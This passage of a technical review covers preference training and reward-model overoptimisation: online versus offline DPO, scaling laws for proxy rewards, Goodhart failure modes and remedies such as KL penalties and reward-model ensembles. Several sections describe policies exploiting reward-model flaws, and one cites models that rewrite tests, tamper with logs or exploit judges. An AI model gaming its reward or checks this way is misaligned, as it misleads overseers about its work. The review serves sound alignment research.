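The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of data, because trying 14 datasets is bound to produce a wider range of results than trying two algorithms. Most of the labels in the best dataset also came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one being trained, so "better data" partly means copying GPT-4's judgements.

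### Fixed answers or the model's own

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their data, because PPO trains on answers the policy has just generated. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these two differences by using one loss, closely related to DPO's, and changing only where the answers came from. On all four datasets, the policy trained on its own current answers reached higher peak performance than the one trained on fixed answers, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence.

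They then tested several explanations for the gap. To see whether the on-policy run did better because it covered more kinds of answer, they saved everything it had generated, shuffled it, and trained a new policy on the result. This helped little on three of the four datasets, though a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Training on answers from the finished on-policy model, which were much better than those in the original data, barely improved on the starting point. Larger policies did not close the gap either. Training on fixed data did help when the data was close to what the starting policy would write.

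Training on fixed data made the policy better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but not at writing answers. The probability of the preferred answers fell during training. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Xu and colleagues' three-answer example is an extreme case of this.

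Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO received fresh answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately for mathematics, with an automatic check of the final answer, and for chat, with a reward model. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
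| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, answers from the current model | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, answers from the current model | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training DPO on freshly generated answers raised its scores by 5, 23 and 12 points. Replacing DPO with GRPO then changed the scores by −1, −4 and +4. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that generates the answers every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates make it possible to generate answers in large batches, which is more efficient.

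The source of the reward affected mathematics scores more than the algorithm or the model size did. With the same algorithm, training only on chat lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on mathematics raised it to 58.7.

Xu and colleagues found that training on fresh answers also improved safety. DPO on a fixed dataset produced safe answers 55% of the time, or 72% if the model had first imitated the dataset's safe answers. Repeatedly generating new answers and labelling them with a reward model raised this to 99.9%, level with PPO, though PPO's answers were more helpful. On difficult programming contest problems, PPO solved 22%, repeated DPO solved 3%, and DPO on fixed programs solved none. The low score for repeated DPO seems to contradict Lanchantin and colleagues. One possible reason is that some of the training programs were not the model's own. In a related test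 on APPS, when the model had failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues used one from the dataset as the preferred answer.

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), many developers compromise by generating one batch of answers with their own model before training and mixing it with existing data. Lambert's *Lecture 9* reports that DPO improved a broad range of skills in three open recipes (Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3), so it can work well with carefully prepared data. DPO is also attractive when each attempt at a task is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it on about 21,000 prepared pairs to train an agent for research tasks, which avoided the cost of running the agent throughout training.

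### Larger and newer base models

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Llama 3 8B, a newer and smaller base model. Both PPO runs in the table below use a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, after PPO | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
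| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, after PPO | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |

Before any preference training, the newer model was already 11 points better at reasoning and coding, more than PPO added to either skill in either model. It was no better at following instructions and only slightly more truthful, but PPO raised both models' scores in those areas by 12 to 16 points. So how much of the progress is credited to RLHF depends heavily on which abilities are measured.

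Ivison and colleagues' ranking of which factors matter most did not fully hold for the newer model, Llama 3. Adding prompts about mathematics and code had lowered Llama 2's score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Llama 3's by nearly 7.

Whether RLHF helps can also depend on the model's size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF lowered small models' benchmark scores but raised nearly all of them for models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Training can matter more than size for human preference. InstructGPT's labellers preferred its smallest version to the much larger GPT-3.

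*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K. The ranking changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58%, DPO scored 49%, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy, scored 39%. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 86%, DPO scored 84%, and supervised fine-tuning, which had beaten SimPO and DPO at the smaller size, scored 76%. Part of SimPO's lead came from formatting its answers as the test required.

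Li also ran DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. With only five runs each, the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. One variant scored 4 points higher and still failed the strict test for significance. Li concludes that model size accounts for about 50 points, on-policy training for about 9 and the choice of loss for about 1. But SimPO's results show that the choice of loss can change scores by more than 10 points. And most of the 50 points come from pretraining, since the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% before Li trained it.

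### Do data and rewards matter most?

For small open models trained on preferences, the experiments support the claim that data and rewards matter more than the algorithm, if on-policy answers count as data. Practitioners say much the same. Lambert calls data the largest factor in whether reinforcement learning succeeds, but also co-wrote the study by Ivison and colleagues, so that study and this opinion are not independent.

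None of these experiments tests the further claim that data matters more than architecture, because none varies the architecture separately. The step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 combines changes in size, pretraining and design, but it shows that gains from better base models can be about as large as those from preference training. Comparing an assistant from 2022 with one from 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much RLHF itself has improved.

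The largest laboratories publish no such breakdown for their own models. They can collect preference data that outside researchers can't, and they train much larger models. Li's rankings of the algorithms reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so results at these sizes are a weak guide to which algorithm works best on the largest models.

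## What happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model?

A better training algorithm raises the reward faster, which helps only while the reward tracks what people want. Past a certain point, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Researchers have measured it using human judges or a second reward model, and have also measured it in models trained with DPO.

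### Measurements with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model. They varied only the KL weight, so each policy ended up a different distance from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written.

Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the correlation between the reward model's scores and the labellers' preferences turned negative. In OpenAI's account, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones, so the reward model became misleading above roughly the top of the range it had learned from.

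The paper includes summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250. A post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a string of question marks, some swearing and "pls". Summaries of other posts followed the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something, often despite a reasonable compromise, with bad effects on several areas of life, and the text ends with a plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the gist of each post.

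The begging may come from a flaw found in tests of later reward models. On posts that told embarrassing stories without asking for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a summary higher about 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about 25% of the time. Such a bias does little harm when a reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but a policy trained for long enough can exploit it on every post.

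Optimising against a hand-written formula gives worse results than optimising against a learned reward model. One such formula, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to optimise ROUGE and several reward models. Summary quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF policy.

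### One reward model for training, another for checking

Human judgements of every policy are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a second reward model as a check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers. The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking. They repeated this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

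Overoptimisation is a different problem from overfitting, although the test for it looks like an ordinary check for overfitting. As Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a model that overfits gets better on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy's reward model scores rise on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores stop matching what users want. Detecting it therefore requires a judge other than the reward model used in training, whereas new prompts are enough to detect overfitting.

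Anthropic's second reward model was only partly independent of the first. Lambert, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, lists three sources of error: the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, it learns from a limited sample of them, and the policy trains too hard against it. A reward model trained on the other half of the data can reveal errors that come from the limited sample, but not errors common to both halves, which the same pool of crowdworkers had labelled. If both reward models had learned the crowdworkers' liking for broken web links, for example, their scores would have continued to agree. Bai and colleagues also warn of such shared failures. The problem may therefore have started before the 150,000 samples at which it became visible.

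They also had crowdworkers compare versions of their final assistant saved at different points in training. The reward model had predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers reported. A good part of the difference arose because the policy was trained by adding one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it.

A policy can also be overoptimised for one goal and undertrained for another. In an earlier Anthropic run, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were well within that range. Bai and colleagues think this is why some early policies kept recommending therapy.

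For much of training in these experiments, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that later work built on. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the policy. The reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that size, because the divergence is at its minimum when the policy hasn't moved.

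### Measuring the whole curve

Fitting a formula to the rise and fall takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the people:

1. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. This is the gold reward.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. A tenth of these were set aside for testing.
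3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO (mostly with no KL penalty), and recorded both the proxy and the gold reward.

They shifted the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled it so that 1 is one standard deviation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

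$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both formulas, α stands for the gain from optimisation and β for how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where it would make the curve infinitely steep, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

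The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta d.$$

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak for best-of-n is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400.

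| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first 16 samples bring nearly four-fifths of the possible gain. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 0.09, because the distance d grows slowly with the number of samples. The gain would disappear entirely at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

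Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gold reward peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence from the initial model is about 20 nats. The gain is gone by 148 nats, which a long training run can reach.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a close fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula has had a weaker test. When fitted to the early part of each curve, it extrapolated reasonably to the rest, but the researchers had already seen those results when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to d and kept rising.

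These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### What moves the peak

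Larger proxy reward models gave higher and later peaks. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. With reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. β is inside an exponential in the formula for the peak, so small changes in it have a large effect. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 nats and the gold reward there by a quarter.

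More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. The threshold depends on the number of different comparisons rather than the amount of training. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes over the same comparisons to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. These labels contained no random disagreement, so a data set labelled by people might well need more comparisons. Gao and colleagues also say that other results inside OpenAI contradicted their finding that larger reward models need as many comparisons as smaller ones to do much better than chance.

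In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. found that a larger policy did not exploit a proxy's flaws sooner, contrary to their expectation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

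The true objective peaks at such different KL divergences under different optimisation methods that KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

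Some of the extra distance doesn't affect the quality of the answers. If a policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always use "Sure", the distance grows by 0.69 nats but the answers get no better or worse. Best-of-n changes the policy only by selecting on the reward, so less of its distance comes from changes like this.

The methods look much more alike when compared at the same proxy reward instead. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that labellers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when their average reward was equal. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but later reached a higher peak gold reward.

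### Why the gold reward falls

It would be natural to blame noise. If a proxy is the gold reward plus random error, then choosing the highest-scoring answers partly means choosing lucky errors. Gao and colleagues work out what follows when the gold reward and the error are independent and both normally distributed. An answer whose proxy reward is above average by some amount has an expected gold reward above average by

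$$\text{(proxy reward above average)} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. With a variance of 1 for each, best-of-10 raises the proxy reward by about 2.2 and the gold reward by 1.1, and best-of-1,000 raises them by about 4.6 and 2.3. Noise like this makes the gains smaller than they look, but more optimisation always brings a better answer on average, so the gold reward never peaks.

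The argument holds only if huge errors are rare enough. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 gets an extra 100 points at random, regardless of quality. Best-of-10 will almost never include such an answer, but best-of-100,000 will almost always pick one, and it will be of average quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model. Even then, the gold reward only falls back to where it started, because errors unrelated to quality don't favour bad answers over good ones. The garbled summaries were plainly worse than the supervised model's, which can happen only if the reward model's errors favour bad answers.

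Gao and colleagues sort the possible causes using a classification of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains noise, and selecting on the proxy also selects on the noise.
- **Causal:** the proxy rewards something that goes along with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to behave much like noise.
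- **Extremal:** the proxy relies on a pattern that holds for ordinary answers and breaks down for extreme ones.
- **Adversarial:** the policy works out how the proxy operates and manipulates it.

They think the extremal kind mainly explains the fall. Suppose that answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that, and that every answer in the comparison data has between 50 and 200 words. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" gets all of those comparisons right, including the held-out ones. But a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers past 300 words, which makes them worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial signs of quality dominate the score on outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

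Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to these causes. Because the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, they attribute the difference between its slope and α to noise. They attribute most of β to the extremal kind, which would mean that β falls as the reward model gets larger because larger models extrapolate better. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper varies one cause while holding the others fixed.

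Adversarial failures could also cause a fall, perhaps a sudden one. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues' survey covers models that rewrite tests, tamper with logs or exploit a judge's blind spots during training. Curves fitted to policies that find a proxy's flaws by trial and error may be a poor guide to policies that can look for them.

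### The same curve under DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven KL weights for each size. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one, rather than by a gold reward.

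At every model size, loosening the KL constraint first raised the win rate and then lowered it. With a loose constraint, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference policy. Stopping after a single pass, the usual precaution, would have been far too late for these runs.

They also tested IPO and SLiC, two variants of DPO with different loss functions. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. IPO overoptimised less than DPO, and the largest model trained with it hardly overoptimised at all. SLiC behaved much like DPO.

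The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support measuring distance with d and a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't show that the formula needs the logarithm.

Model size mattered more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than larger models under the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The two findings are compatible because under DPO the policy is also its own reward model. Enlarging it improves both, whereas Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy and kept the proxy reward model the same. The smallest models also relied most on length as a guide to which answers were better.

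The usual training statistics did not predict any of this. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' explanation that the comparisons do not determine a single policy, as in Xu and colleagues' example with three answers.

### What a gold reward model leaves untested

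Gao and colleagues treated the score of one reward model, the gold model, as the truth. They therefore measured how far a proxy departs from the process that labelled its data, but not how far the labels depart from what people want, which they name as the main limitation of their work. In the 2017 experiment where a robot only appeared to grasp an object, the reward model's scores matched the judges' mistaken judgements, so a gold model in the judges' position would have shown no overoptimisation.

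In the riddle about the sponge, for example, when n reached 30,000, the proxy picked an answer saying that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the extra optimisation had improved the answer by the experiment's measure.

The gold model may also have been too similar to the proxies. All of them were GPT-3 models with an added scoring layer, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. The gold model had learned from comparisons of ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones are extrapolations too. Where it shared a proxy's errors, its scores would have understated the damage, so human ratings may peak earlier than these curves suggest.

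Nearly all of the results also come from one set of prompts and one family of models, although the researchers saw visually similar curves for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web. The shape of the curve is better supported than any number on it, because it appears whether the judges are human labellers, a gold model or GPT-4. A developer can expect a peak but can't use published coefficients to predict where it will be for a new policy and reward model. The developer has to find it using judgements made independently of the reward model.

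## What delays overoptimisation, and by how much?

Developers can delay overoptimisation by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy, making the reward model harder to exploit, or training the reward model on more and newer comparisons. In experiments with small models, some of these remedies prevented overoptimisation across the whole range tested, while others only delayed it. How well they work depends largely on whether the reward model's errors are random or shared by all the reward models or judges.

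### The KL penalty

The usual RLHF objective includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. The weight made no difference to the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle sooner and closer to its starting point, which had the same effect as ending the run early. At the same distance, penalised policies earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the proxy became more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

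Stopping early is useful to a developer who knows where the peak is. Without that knowledge, a developer may set a KL penalty too weak to prevent the decline or strong enough to lose much of the possible gain. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO against single reward models after deliberately mislabelling 25% of the comparisons. A KL weight of 0.2 was needed to prevent a decline, and it significantly reduced the gold reward.

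The formula for the best policy shows why a small KL weight, λ, is risky. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), so if the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the answer's weight is too large by a factor of exp(0.5/λ). That factor is 1.6 at λ = 1, 7.4 at λ = 0.25 and 148 at λ = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this result, in which the gold reward lost by optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's errors and with 1/λ.

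They also work out how much reward any method can gain for a given KL divergence. For the best policy,

$$\text{gain in average reward} = \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

In the earlier example with two equally likely answers worth 1 and 0, the two divergences at λ = 1 are 0.11 and 0.12. Their sum, 0.23, equals the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.73. The gain can also be estimated before training from the reference policy's answers and their scores.

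On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. But an algorithm that comes closer to the limit wouldn't necessarily delay overoptimisation, because best-of-n and PPO behave similarly at the same proxy reward.

### Rare, enormous errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally gives a huge score by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this by constructing a policy that copies the reference policy nearly all the time but, with probability 1/t, gives an answer that scores more than t points above average. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of how many times more likely those answers are than under the reference policy.

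Whether the cost rises or falls with t depends on how rare such answers were to begin with. The table compares normally distributed rewards (standard deviation 1) with heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³.

| Score t | How often the policy gives such an answer | KL cost, normal rewards (nats) | KL cost, heavy-tailed rewards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.49 |
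| 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 |

When rewards are normally distributed, the KL penalty for pursuing extreme scores becomes prohibitively large. When the distribution has a heavy tail, that penalty is close to zero, so no KL weight can rule out a policy that earns enormous rewards from errors in the reward alone.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tests whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence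 of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

So the catastrophic case seems unlikely for reward models like these, although no search can cover every possible string. Capping the reward would rule it out, but a cap can be harmful in tasks where extreme outcomes can really happen. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to care about very large losses.

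Light tails alone do not make optimisation safe, however. *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends the result for normally distributed noise to other light-tailed errors. Harder optimisation keeps improving the answers if the errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. The errors of Gao and colleagues' reward models were probably not independent of quality.

Suppose that quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero but vary twice as much as quality does. Almost all the highest scores then go to these middling answers when they have large positive errors. The chosen answers therefore end up no more than one standard deviation better than average, however strongly one selects for high scores. The paper concludes that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason why RLHF works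 with imperfect rewards.

### A stricter penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too lenient towards answers that have become far more likely than before. They add a chi-squared penalty, which averages the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

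An answer that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL divergence and as 1,000 in C.

C is useful because it limits how wrong the reward model can be about the new policy's answers. Suppose the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on answers from the reference policy. Reweighting those answers to match the new policy, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\text{error}| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

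If ε is 0.1 and C is 4, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most 0.2. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a bound. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, but C is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, so their analysis does not cover heavy tails, but the chi-squared penalty would have prevented the exploit in that row. It would still fail if the tail were heavy enough to have infinite variance.

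The stricter penalty also lowers the limit on how much more likely a single answer can become. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times more likely. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that limit to around 11 times.

Applying the idea to DPO takes a small change to the loss. Where DPO uses ln z, with z the ratio of new to old probability, the new method, χPO, uses z + ln z, and it clips extreme values. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts with each method, three times per setting, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline:

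| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is too small to matter at DPO's usual setting, one pass with a weight of 0.05. A badly chosen setting does much less harm to χPO. With the weaker penalty, DPO became useless while χPO stayed near 50%. But χPO also got worse between the second and fourth passes at the higher weight. Its best result was barely above DPO's, so a developer who already tunes DPO carefully would gain little on this task.

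### Several reward models instead of one

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the new output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by taking the average and subtracting a multiple of the variance. Suppose that one of the five greatly overrates answer A:

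| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The plain average still picks A, so a policy could learn to exploit the one faulty reward model. Both cautious rules pick B.

Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule up to 12,500 samples, with or without flipped labels. The plain average overoptimised when labels were flipped.

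At 12,500 samples, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. These gaps include the gold reward lost by optimising against the single model past its peak. A developer who stopped at that peak would therefore gain less by switching to an ensemble.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This was a twentieth of the weight a single reward model needed, and it didn't noticeably reduce the gold reward. Ensembles still helped with larger proxy reward models and with more training data, so a developer can combine them with either.

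Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons. At Google, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and keeping news summaries faithful to the article.

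On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about answers chosen by optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time on the first two tasks. Disagreement over summaries grew during RLHF, especially when the KL weight was low.

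Reward models built on the same pretrained model made more similar mistakes. When one selected an answer, the others also overrated it, while reward models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. Anthropic's check with a second reward model had the same weakness, because both models were pretrained on the same data.

Ensembles with different pretraining generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, and both did better than a single reward model. But the members of even the more varied ensembles shared faults. Policies trained with them wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was quality. Every reward model had learned these preferences from the same comparisons, so even the lowest of the five scores was too high for these summaries.

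The statistics of averaging explain both sets of results. If each reward model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n reward models has an error variance of

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of the error by 80% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance by 40%, and adding more models can't cut it by more than 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the policy trained on an ensemble. As the ensemble grows, this policy approaches the one trained on the gold reward if the errors are unbiased, but not if the reward models share errors.

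Ensembles work best against errors that come from chance, such as those that depend on the random seed. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their label errors were also of this kind, unlike errors from a bias that most human judges share. Ensembles of separately pretrained models are more varied and help further, but pretraining several language models is far more expensive than fine-tuning one several times.

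### Repeated rounds

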